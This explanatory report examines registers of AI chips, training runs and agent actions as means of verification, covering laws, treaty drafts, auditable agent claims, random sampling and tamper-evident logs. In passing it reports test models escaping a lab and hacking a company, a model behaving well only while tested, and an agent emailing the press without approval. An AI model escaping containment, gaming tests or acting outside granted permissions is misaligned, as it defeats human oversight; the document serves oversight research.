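# Registers of AI Compute Use and Agent Actions as a Means of Verification

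## What is a register of AI compute or agent actions, and what is it meant to verify?

A register of AI compute (computing power) or agent actions is a list of entries about AI chips, the computing work that runs on them, or what AI agents do. The law requires someone to file the entries, and an authority can consult them. The register is meant to let outsiders check what companies and states claim about the AI systems they build and run. The operator is the company or state whose chips, models or agents a claim concerns. The verifier is the outside party that checks the claim. Under a domestic law, the verifier is a regulator; under a treaty, it is another state or an international body.

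### Chips, FLOP and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the program that uses them. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring how far off its output is, and adjusting the weights slightly, thousands or millions of times. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much smaller round of training that shapes how the model behaves. Inference is using the trained model to do work, such as answering a question. Developers do large-scale training and inference on specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, wired together in clusters of thousands or more. Most of these chips can do both, so an inspector can't tell which one a cluster is doing just by seeing the chips.

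Training runs are usually measured by their total FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) assumes that an H100 chip performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs nearly 28 million chip-hours (one chip working for one hour), or about 13,000 chips for three months. Real runs take longer because the chips never reach their full rated speed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about three hundred times less than the run in this example.

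These quantities are why so many proposals begin with compute. Large clusters take up buildings and can be counted, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, which gives a register an obvious place to start.

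Agents need a different kind of record. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as email, code or a browser. The model only produces output. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the tool calls in that output, returns the results to the model and starts the next step. The harness usually writes the agent's log too, so the operator's own software is often the only source of a step-by-step account.

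### Six things a register could list

The simplest register lists chips and links each chip's serial number to its current owner. Shavit's version, a "chip owner directory", covers each chip from the factory through packaging and sale, and must be updated whenever an owner resells or loses one. A register of computing clusters lists each cluster's owner, its site, the number and type of its chips, and how they connect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, counts a cluster as large if a single entity controls the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if the chips are in many places. According to the paper, listing every chip separately helps a verifier but is not strictly necessary.

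A register of training runs would have one entry per run, recording who trained the model, when, on which chips and with how many FLOP. An entry alone is only the operator's claim, so Shavit would have the operator also keep a "training transcript" containing the settings, the data in the order of use, and copies of the weights saved during training. Because operators guard these files closely, they would submit only hashes, which are short digital fingerprints that change if a file changes, and open the files themselves later on a cluster that both the operator and the verifier trust.

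A workload is a wider category than a training run. It is any computing work run on a set of chips, whether that work trains a model, serves one to users or simulates the climate. An entry would list the chips involved, the start and end times, the kind of work, and fingerprints of the code, model and data. If every workload has an entry, a verifier can add up the hours and check whether they account for all of the chips' time, whereas a list of training runs alone leaves the remaining hours unexplained. Shavit proposes that the chips supply part of the evidence. At random moments, a chip's built-in software would copy the weights in its memory and store a fingerprint of them.

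For agents, a register could list identities or actions. An identity entry would hold the agent's name and version, the model it runs on, the tools it may call, the controls around it, such as an approval step, and the party responsible for it. Such an entry shows what the agent could do, so an action register is needed to record what it did. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of an action entry, in which version 2.4.1 of a document agent, acting for a user named Alvarez, calls its email tool at 10:02 on 4 March 2026. The entry also holds the recipient, a fingerprint of the attachment, and the number of the permission under which the agent sent it.

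### From declaration to verification

An entry in a register is an operator's declaration about its chips, work or agents, which nobody has checked yet. Verification begins after the entry is filed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification broadly as any process by which states can assess one another's compliance with an agreement. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that self-reporting, which several jurisdictions already require, does not replace outside oversight.

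Declarations are still useful because they contain a limited number of specific claims that inspectors can check. Without them, a verifier has to work out from raw data what a cluster has been doing, which Harack and colleagues note is very difficult even when nobody is trying to hide anything. Inspection regimes therefore tend to both check what parties declared and look for what they left out. Shavit assumes an operator that will break the rule if it benefits from doing so, but only if it can still appear compliant. A register without checks is of little use against such an operator.

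A record can be good or bad in four separate ways, and the example of the email agent shows each of them.

Integrity means that nobody has changed an entry since it was written. If an engineer goes back a week later and changes an email's logged sending time from 10:02 to 9:02, the log has lost its integrity. A hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, makes such an edit detectable, provided that someone else holds a fingerprint from before the edit for comparison.

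Accuracy means that the entry correctly describes the event. Suppose the harness logs an email as sent to the firm's lawyer when it went to a newspaper. The entry was false when it was written, and a hash chain will preserve it unchanged.

Completeness means that every event that should have an entry has one. In one of Zhao's constructed cases, the signed log records three emails and passes every test for tampering, but the firm's mail gateway, which all outgoing mail must pass through, shows four from the agent's account. If the agent sent the fourth, the log is incomplete. Completeness is the hardest property to prove because an unrecorded event leaves nothing in the log to examine.

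Compliance means that the recorded activity follows the rule. An unapproved email to a journalist breaks a rule that requires approval, even if the log has no gaps and its entry for the email is accurate and unaltered.

Financial auditors have long distinguished some of these properties. An international auditing standard that Zhao borrows from separates "occurrence" (the recorded events happened) from completeness. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what decision records must preserve, likewise separates a record's fidelity from its conformance with a rule. In discussions of AI logs, people easily confuse these properties, most often when a vendor presents a tamper-evident log as a complete record.

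### The task in four parts

Baker and colleagues ask what a verifier would have to establish to be confident that all large-scale AI computing keeps to a rule. By large-scale they mean work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. They arrive at four requirements:

- The declared work is truly described. The operator really did train the model, or generate the outputs, in the way it reported.
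- The declared work is allowed. An operator might report a deployment quite honestly and hope that nobody notices the missing approval.
- The known clusters do no undeclared work on a large scale.
- No large undeclared clusters exist, whether tucked inside a known data centre or standing somewhere on their own.

If all four hold, every large use of compute complies, although in practice a verifier will have only some degree of confidence in each. In the vocabulary above, the first is accuracy, the second is compliance, and the last two are completeness, first of the work and then of the machines. Integrity isn't listed separately because an altered entry is a false description, which accuracy already rules out.

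The breakdown is useful mainly because it shows where verification is weakest. An operator who wants to cheat will choose the part where detection is least likely, so excellent checks on declared training runs achieve little if ten thousand chips can sit in an unlisted warehouse. Baker and colleagues add that an operator could combine a small evasion under one heading with a small one under another to produce a large violation. They suggest setting the threshold for each part lower than the threshold for the whole, for example at half of it.

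Harack and colleagues designed their approach for industrial-scale computing and say that it need not catch small deployments. It fits agents less well, and they call the verification of agents, and of AI systems that use outside tools, underexplored. The same four questions still apply to an agent register: whether the logged actions happened as described, whether the rules allowed them, whether the known agents took any unlogged actions, and whether the operator runs agents that it never listed.

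### Three claims to test

How much a register can verify depends on the claim. Three claims of the kind an operator might make will serve as tests.

"We trained no model above 10^26 FLOP" is a negative claim about compute. The figure is the sort that laws use as a compute threshold, the amount above which a duty such as reporting begins. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence of various kinds to show that it lacks one. Shavit concedes that a company could disclose transcripts of its large permitted runs without proving that it had trained nothing else. But compute is finite, so the more of its chips' time an operator can account for, the less remains for a hidden run.

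Zhao examines the seemingly precise claim "A person approves every external email our agent sends." It doesn't specify the period, the version of the approval policy, the record that would settle it, or who writes that record. Zhao's repaired version is much narrower. It covers only emails with attachments sent in March under version 3 of a stated policy, and it allows one approval to cover a batch of documents for one recipient. Because the original claim is about every email, a single one shown to have gone out without approval refutes it, while supporting it requires evidence about all of them.

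"This model was deployed only with its safeguards on" is a claim about the conditions under which a model runs. Safeguards are measures such as filters that block certain requests or checks on what the model produces, and Baker and colleagues think rules about them can often be written as rules about inputs and outputs. The word "only" makes the claim hard to verify, because testing the public product will not reveal a private deployment inside the company or a ministry, and a dishonest operator might recognise the test and behave well until it ends. Copies of the weights may also run on machines that no register covers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that favours halting the development of powerful AI. Its *Summary* of its verification work calls monitoring every copy of a deployed model a difficult challenge, but one that may be manageable if developers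 can keep the weights safe from theft in a small number of data centres.

### Where the idea came from

The current discussion goes back to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), a report by 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. By then, AI developers had published many ethical principles that were not binding and that outsiders could not check. The report proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", which are falsifiable statements that evidence can support or count against. Its ten recommendations included standards for audit trails in safety-critical uses of AI, and a trial in which at least one laboratory would measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project. The report did not propose a compulsory register, and it warned that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

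Shavit turned the general idea into a design for catching forbidden training runs, modelled on nuclear inspections. Its three parts were logs on the chips, transcripts at the data centre and the directory of chip owners. He presented it as a set of open problems rather than something ready to build. By 2025, the UN board's brief described a lighter scheme. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company renting out the chips would check for that notice before granting access.

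In the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for international action. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, arguing that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the aim. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company. In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities.

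The employees' statement does not specify a tool, and its signatories differ over what they want. The OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam signed it but said he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability are developed within a jurisdiction. To do this, an authority would first need a way to learn who is training what, and on which chips.

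## Which registers already exist or have been formally proposed?

Laws now in force or about to take effect mostly require the registration of models, companies and safety documents. They seldom require the registration of computing work, and they barely cover the actions of agents. A company that trains a very large model may have to notify the European Commission and publish a safety plan under California law, but neither duty requires it to report what else it uses its chips for.

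### What developers must file

The United States came closest to a compute register with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025. The order required companies to report the training of any model above 10^26 FLOP, along with their security measures and safety test results. Owners of large clusters also had to report the clusters' location and total capacity, as described in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a proposal from the Centre for Future Generations. The threshold for clusters was 10^20 FLOP per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes a further duty on cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a highly capable model. It also criticizes both the order and the EU's AI Act for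 not developing practical means of checking, such as random inspections.

The EU's duty is in force. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission when a general-purpose model reaches 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission puts the cost of such a run in the tens of millions of euros. The developer has two weeks from when the model crosses the threshold or when it becomes known that it will, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Those two weeks can start before training ends because developers allocate the compute for a large run well in advance, according to the Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.

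The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm across the EU). The Commission decides whether to accept this argument. It must also ensure that a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk is published and kept current. If it learns of a model that nobody reported, it can still designate it as posing systemic risk, but Article 52 contains no method for finding such models.

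The Commission's AI Office may also evaluate a model when the information it has gathered from the developer is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, according to RGPD's *Article 92*. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request source code or access through an API, the interface by which other software uses a model. Blue Note Logic's *Article 92* notes that a developer who fails to give access faces a fine. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the notification duty applies from 2 August 2025, but the testing power and the fines apply only from 2 August 2026. For a year, the Commission therefore received notifications but could neither test the models under this power nor enforce the duty with fines.

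Current tests examine the model, so an evaluator who questions it through an API can learn what it can do but not how many FLOP were used to train it. Catching a company that wrongly put its training run at just under 10^25 FLOP, and so never notified, would require other evidence, perhaps its documents or code.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the thresholds in the EU, the US and the UK and found that none attaches an obligation to inference, the computation a model performs in use. But a developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer or sample many answers to each problem. In the paper's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 with heavy inference. The smaller training run would trigger neither threshold, although the European Commission could still designate the model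 on other grounds.

American states have partly filled the gap left by the revoked order, mainly by requiring disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, report publicly on each new frontier model when they release it, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of models. Covered developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days. The law therefore produces documents and incident reports, but no register entry for an ordinary training run.

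New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026. It uses the same compute figure and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Registration identifies a company that the state can question or sue, but it doesn't account for the company's chips. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, but their usefulness for verification depends on whether the auditor sees the underlying computing records or only the paperwork.

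Under China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, a company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file its name, the type of algorithm, its field of use, and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. Interim measures of 2023 extended the filing to generative AI services of the same kind and added a security assessment. Authorities inspecting such a service can require the company to explain its training data and how the algorithm works. Because the rules cover only services that can influence the public, a company could train a very large model for internal use without filing anything under them.

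### Logs and identities for agents

The EU comes closest to registering what AI systems do. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the logs only have to cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that the supplier and the organisation using the system need for their own monitoring.

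The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Legislators can specify an event log in this much detail when the activity consists of separate searches.

Companies keep these logs themselves and don't file them with an authority, though a national authority can ask for them. Article 19 of the EU AI Act, in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Article 26 requires the same of organisations that use the systems. An agent that writes emails for a law firm would probably be exempt, because the Act classifies systems as high-risk based on their use rather than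 their autonomy.

No one has to comply yet. The duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

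Suppliers will have to file a description of each high-risk system in an EU database. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Omnibus kept this registration mandatory even for systems in a sensitive field that qualify for an exemption from the high-risk rules, but reduced the information required.

Estonia's plan for agent identities attracted much more attention, and has since shrunk. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an "AI personal identification code", as ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reported. The aim was to limit agents' access. A person who wants an assistant to deal with the state may now have to give it access to everything, whereas a separate identity could restrict it to viewing data, preparing a document or making payments up to a set amount.

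*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) gives a personal account of the design then under discussion. Each person would receive one extra code, probably beginning with 9, in a separate register, and could run dozens of agents through that code. Permissions attached to the code would work like those Estonia already uses between people, where the record shows who granted a power, to whom, for what purpose and until when.

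ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* later described the June announcement as a communications tactic. Anni Lehari, who leads the state's project on agents, told the broadcaster that there would be no personal codes. She said the important thing is that officials can link an agent to the person it acts for, who remains responsible. The project has a budget of €1 million and runs to the end of 2028. Lehari said the state has neither an overview nor a secure way of letting AI operate within its roughly 800 public services.

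Even the original plan would have registered permissions, not actions, though it might have improved records kept by others. Ilves points out that when an agent files a tax return through its owner's login, the tax office's system shows only the owner. If the agent had a separate code, the office's ordinary log could distinguish it from its owner.

### Proposals that begin with the machines

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would require each state to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, regardless of how it is used. This unit expresses any mix of chips as the number of H100s with the same computing speed. States would submit the list to a new international technical body within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it at least every 90 days.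 The list would give each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, how they connect, and their serial numbers where available. States would announce transfers of chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until the body had arranged certification of its destruction, so a state could not account for a missing chip just by saying it had broken.

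Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and the cluster threshold in Biden's order was about 6,000 times higher. The treaty's low threshold is consistent with its limits on training. The draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. At full rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second. A cluster that size, just small enough to stay off the register, would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which makes a banned run impractically slow. But it would reach 10^22 in about a week, so a run just large enough to need approval could take place on unregistered machines.

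Before any training run between the two limits, the developer's government would report the training code, data and estimated FLOP. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could later ask for saved copies of the model or order a pause. This is much stronger than the EU's procedure because the verifier examines the entry before the run starts and can stop it. It is also far more intrusive, since a company would have to show its training code to a rival government's inspectors. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist and describe their thresholds as best guesses.

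CFG's Global Compute Registry is a milder proposal, addressed to the G7 countries. Owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location, capacity and any change of ownership. When they gave someone else access, they would also report who the user was and what kind of work the user planned. The proposal does not define "large" and includes no inspections or penalties. Its first aim is to find out who controls compute, so that member states can then write standards.

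*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes national registers in which developers would enter a frontier model before deploying it publicly. They would give its size, training compute, data, hardware, security measures and test results, and confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Governments would keep the registers and could fine non-compliant companies a percentage of their turnover. They would also require businesses to check that a model is registered before using it, which would make an unregistered model hard to sell. This requirement would put no pressure on a developer that doesn't sell its model, and a model kept inside the company wouldn't need to be registered.

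McKernon and colleagues compare their proposal with registers in other industries, including one that might be a model for a stronger version. American laboratories that handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must disclose which ones they hold and who has access, and officials inspect the laboratories to confirm the disclosures.

In most of these schemes the operator, or its own government, writes the entries. Heim and colleagues would give part of the job to cloud companies, which could act as a second writer, meaning a party outside the operator's control that keeps its own record of the same events. Cloud companies already measure what customers use in order to bill them, and they can see basic technical data about how their hardware runs. Heim and colleagues think this data is probably enough to distinguish large-scale training from inference and to estimate how much compute a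 job consumed, without reading the customer's code. The data can't show what the customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test.

They would extend identity checks from foreign customers to domestic ones working at frontier scale, much as banks must know who their clients are. A cloud company could also refuse to serve a customer that broke the rules. Ansari doubts that the checks transfer easily to inference. Identifying a customer who books a cluster for months is fairly simple, but doing anything useful with a large volume of small requests that software generates automatically is much harder.

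Independence is a bigger problem, because many leading developers own their data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the companies that do. Heim and colleagues would apply the rules to internal use as well, so that a company couldn't avoid them by not calling itself a customer. That closes a legal loophole, but when one company both trains the model and meters the chips, no second party records the compute use.

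### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What triggers an entry | Contents | Who writes it | Who can check it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Training above 10^26 FLOP; owning a very large cluster | Training activity, security, test results; cluster site and capacity | Developer or cluster owner | Commerce Department, without a system of random inspections | Those of the Defense Production Act, the order's legal basis |
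| EU AI Act, Article 52 (in force) | Training compute of 10^25 FLOP | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Developer | AI Office, which can test the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 (in force) | A model above 10^26 FLOP; its release; a safety incident | Safety framework, model report, incident report | Developer | Attorney general, by lawsuit | Up to $1 million per violation |
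| New York RAISE Act (registration from November 2026) | A model above 10^26 FLOP; a safety incident | Registration, safety plan, incident report | Developer | A new state office; attorney general, by lawsuit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| China's algorithm and generative AI filings (in force) | Launch of a service that can sway the public | Algorithm type and use, self-assessment, security assessment | Company offering the service | Authorities, who can inspect and demand explanations | Warnings, suspension, fines |
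| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 (from December 2027) | Relevant events while a high-risk system runs | Event log, which companies keep and do not file | The system's own software | National authority, on request | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Estonian agent identities (under discussion) | A person authorises an agent | Link to the person; limits on the agent's powers | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
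| MIRI draft treaty | A cluster above 16 H100-equivalents; a run above 10^22 FLOP | Chips and connections; code, data and planned FLOP | States | Technical body; US and Chinese inspectors | Sanctions, and disruption of the project as a last resort |
| CFG's compute register | Owning a large cluster or giving access to it | Site, capacity, user and type of use | Cluster owner | Unspecified | Unspecified |
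| McKernon and colleagues' model registers | Public deployment of a frontier model | Model size, compute, data, security, tests | Developer | Government; business users check that an entry exists | Percentage of turnover |
| Heim and colleagues' cloud records | A customer's use of compute at frontier scale | Customer identity, type of work, compute used | Cloud company | Cloud company and regulator | Loss of access to compute |

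Very few of these schemes have one entry per event. The EU's biometric logs do, and so would the treaty's reports of training runs and the cloud companies' usage records. California and New York also collect reports of events, but only of those that went wrong. The other schemes mainly describe companies, models, machines or permissions. An authority can use such entries to work out whom to question and what to expect, and without them it would have little to compare an event log with. But even an accurate entry for a model doesn't show what its developer did with it on a given day.

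When reporting duties begin at a compute threshold, the authority also can't tell an operator that stayed below the threshold from one that crossed it and hid the fact. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, an operator that trained no model above it files nothing, and neither does a dishonest operator that did. In both cases, the authority has no entry to test. A register of clusters avoids this problem because operators must list their machines even if they say they did nothing unusual with them, and an inspector can then ask what the machines were doing. Among the schemes above, only the revoked American order, the draft treaty and CFG's proposal include such a register, and none of them is law today.

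EU regulators can test a model's behaviour and Chinese regulators can demand an explanation of its algorithm, but neither power includes an independent count of chip-hours. Verification is weaker still for agents. If a firm says a person approves every external email its agent sends, none of these laws requires it to file anything about this, and a regulator who doubted the claim would have to start by asking for the firm's own log.

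## What can a complete record establish, and what can it not?

A regulator that obtained the firm's log would still have to decide what it proves. For Zhao, that depends first on how the firm words its claim. A claim about an agent is "auditable" if it specifies four things before anyone looks at the evidence:

- the policy that the agent must follow, including the version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
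- the records that would settle the claim, which the verifier must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for getting from the records to a verdict.

The claim "our agent is safe" meets none of the four conditions. Professional auditors require similar conditions before accepting a job, including that suitable criteria exist and that the evidence can be obtained.

A claim in this form has three possible verdicts. It is contradicted if the records establish that at least one action it covers broke the policy. It is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every such action, and each one followed the policy. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the verifier should name the missing record.

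### The March emails

Zhao tests the repaired claim about the agent's March emails against records constructed for teaching. Under the policy, P-7, the agent needs a "grant", a permission issued by the firm's authorization server, for each email with an attachment that it sends outside the firm. The grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint, and a signed-in person must approve it before the email goes out. The agent, the authorization server, and the mail gateway each keep a log relevant to the claim. The server's log records grants, and the gateway's records deliveries.

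Suppose the verifier starts with only the agent's configuration, which lets the agent email any address and includes an approval step. The configuration contains no emails, so the verifier cannot tell from it whether the claim about March is true.

The email of 4 March met the policy. The agent's log includes a grant for it, the server logged Alvarez's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and fingerprint. The March claim still cannot be decided, because the verifier has to match every other delivery in the same way.

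On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address. Its chat interface logged a confirmation under Alvarez's account, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant for the email. A click in the agent's own interface is not a grant, so the email broke P-7. This violation contradicts the whole March claim, regardless of the other emails.

For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. No surviving record contains a grant, but the lost log might have, so the email is undecidable and reporting a violation would be a mistake. Zhao would report the lost log as a separate failure. That seems necessary, since an operator could otherwise hide a contradiction by losing the log that would reveal it.

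The last email appears in the gateway's log but not in the agent's signed log, and it has no grant either. Nothing establishes that the agent sent it, because the gateway records only the account, which a person could also have used. The email therefore doesn't establish a second contradiction. If the gateway had also recorded which program connected to it, that might have shown whether the agent sent the email.

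### Why a possible omission rules out support

The general argument assumes that the operator writes its own log and may leave actions out, but never invents any. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the operator can't alter their records. A decision rule is "sound" if it never wrongly returns "supported" or "contradicted".

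Two different histories of the same month can produce identical logs. In one, the agent sent emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sent *c* without a grant and left *c* out of its log. A verifier who has only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases. Since "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, the verdict must be "undecidable". This proves what Zhao calls the same-records lemma.

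It follows that some claims that no violation occurred can never be supported, however many conforming entries the register contains. This is the case when, whatever actually happened, one more violation could have occurred without changing any independent record. If such a claim is false, "supported" is the wrong verdict. If it is true, a violation could still have occurred that the operator left out of the register. The records would be the same but the claim would be false, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable".

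The same reasoning applies to approvals. If only the operator recorded them, the verifier can't exclude a history in which nobody approved anything.

Refuting the claim takes much less. The verifier needs one action that the claim covers and a complete grant log with no grant for it. The action did take place, and a complete log would contain any grant for it, so the claim must be false. Because the violation is a missing approval, the verifier needs a full record of approvals for the relevant period, but not a full record of emails.

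The proofs are short, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. The lemma sets a very high standard, since a single conceivable history can block support, however unlikely it is. Regulators usually act on less than certainty, and auditors usually handle the difference by sampling, which Zhao leaves aside. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient. A gateway log can't support the claim if the agent has another way to send mail.

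### The same argument for a training limit

The claim "We trained no model above 10^26 FLOP" is also too vague to test. The operator must first specify which subsidiaries and contractors "we" includes, which period the claim covers, and whether the total includes fine-tuning or the compute used to generate training data.

Suppose a developer has filed accurate entries for 40 training runs, the largest of which used 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Those might be all its runs, or it might also have done a 41st, using 2 × 10^26 FLOP on chips that nobody had listed. The 40 entries would be the same in both cases, so a register of training runs can't on its own support a claim that the developer did no larger run, even if every entry is true.

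One authenticated run above the limit would refute the claim. This case is simpler than the email case because the violation is an event, so the verifier doesn't have to show that something is absent.

To support the claim, the verifier has to rule out the 41st run. For emails, this requires a second record of everything sent. For compute, the operator can instead show that its chips had too few unexplained hours left for such a run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "compute accounting". The argument covers only chips the verifier knows about.

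Having to account for every chip-hour also gives the operator a reason to invent entries, which Zhao's model assumes it never does. A firm gains little by inventing emails that its agent didn't send, but an operator could invent a month of inference to hide a month of forbidden training. The verifier therefore has to test the entries in the register as well as look for missing ones.

### How far random checks go

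A large data centre produces too many records for anyone to check them all. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that takes fingerprints of all data entering and leaving a data centre, while the operator keeps the data. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints and demands the data behind them. A separate secure facility then compares that data with the declared work.

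If a share *p* of the records is false, one random check misses with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* checks all miss with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The probability of finding at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. In Cankaya and colleagues' example, 0.1% of records are false and the verifier makes 3,200 checks. All of them miss with probability 0.999^3200, or about 4%, so the verifier finds a false record about 96% of the time. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the register, so 3,200 checks work as well for a billion records as for a million.

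If 0.1% of a million entries are false, 3,200 random checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the thousand false entries. If only one entry is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of finding it, and the verifier would have to check 960,000 entries to raise that chance to 96%. Random checks are therefore good at catching an operator that misreports regularly but nearly useless for catching one that does it once. This matters for a claim about every email, because a single exception makes the claim false.

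Large training runs are easier to catch this way, provided the verifier samples chip-hours instead of entries. An operator with a million H100s has about 8.8 billion chip-hours a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes at least 0.3% of them. If the operator disguised that run, 3,200 randomly chosen chip-hours would almost certainly include some of it. If the verifier sampled entries, the operator could record the whole run as one entry among a million, and the sample would probably miss it.

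The formula assumes that checking a false entry always reveals that it is false. That is optimistic for AI workloads, because repeating the same computation doesn't always give exactly the same output. If only half of the checks on false entries reveal them, the 96% falls to about 80%.

The verifier samples only from entries that exist, so no number of checks will reveal one that the operator never filed. Cankaya and colleagues reduce this problem by having their device, rather than the operator, write the list of traffic. Their work does not cover undeclared chips at other sites.

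To find missing entries, a verifier has to sample in the other direction, drawing items from a list that the operator doesn't write and looking each one up in the register. Financial auditors do this when they trace a third party's confirmation into a company's books. If the agent's log omitted 0.1% of the deliveries in the mail gateway's log, checking 3,200 random deliveries from the gateway's log would have the same 96% chance of finding an omission. An email that bypassed the gateway and was missing from the agent's log would remain undetected.

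### Is a signed log enough?

One could object that tamper-evident logs already reveal omissions. According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), the usual definition of such a log requires that later changes, deletions and gaps all be detectable. By that definition, an email missing from the log should leave a detectable gap.

Whether a log reveals a missing entry depends on when the omission happens. Suppose a log has a hundred numbered entries, and someone deletes entry 57 a week after it was written. The deletion breaks both the numbering and the chain of fingerprints. But if the software never recorded an email the agent sent, the next event becomes entry 57, so the log has no gap and every signature is valid.

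Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a strong version of such a log, described in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder chains the entries together and regularly publishes a fingerprint of the latest batch on a public blockchain, at a cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. In their tests it detected every edit, deletion and reordering, and every attempt to show different versions of the log to different people, with no false alarms. But they call completeness "an explicit non-goal", because the recorder protects only the events that reach it. Once an attacker controls the machine, the recorder can't guarantee that new entries are true either. Zhao makes the same reply to the objection, and cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

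The objection is strongest for a design like the one in *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026). Because recorders outside the agent's control write the record and number the events on each channel, a dropped entry leaves a visible gap, but only on the channels they watch.

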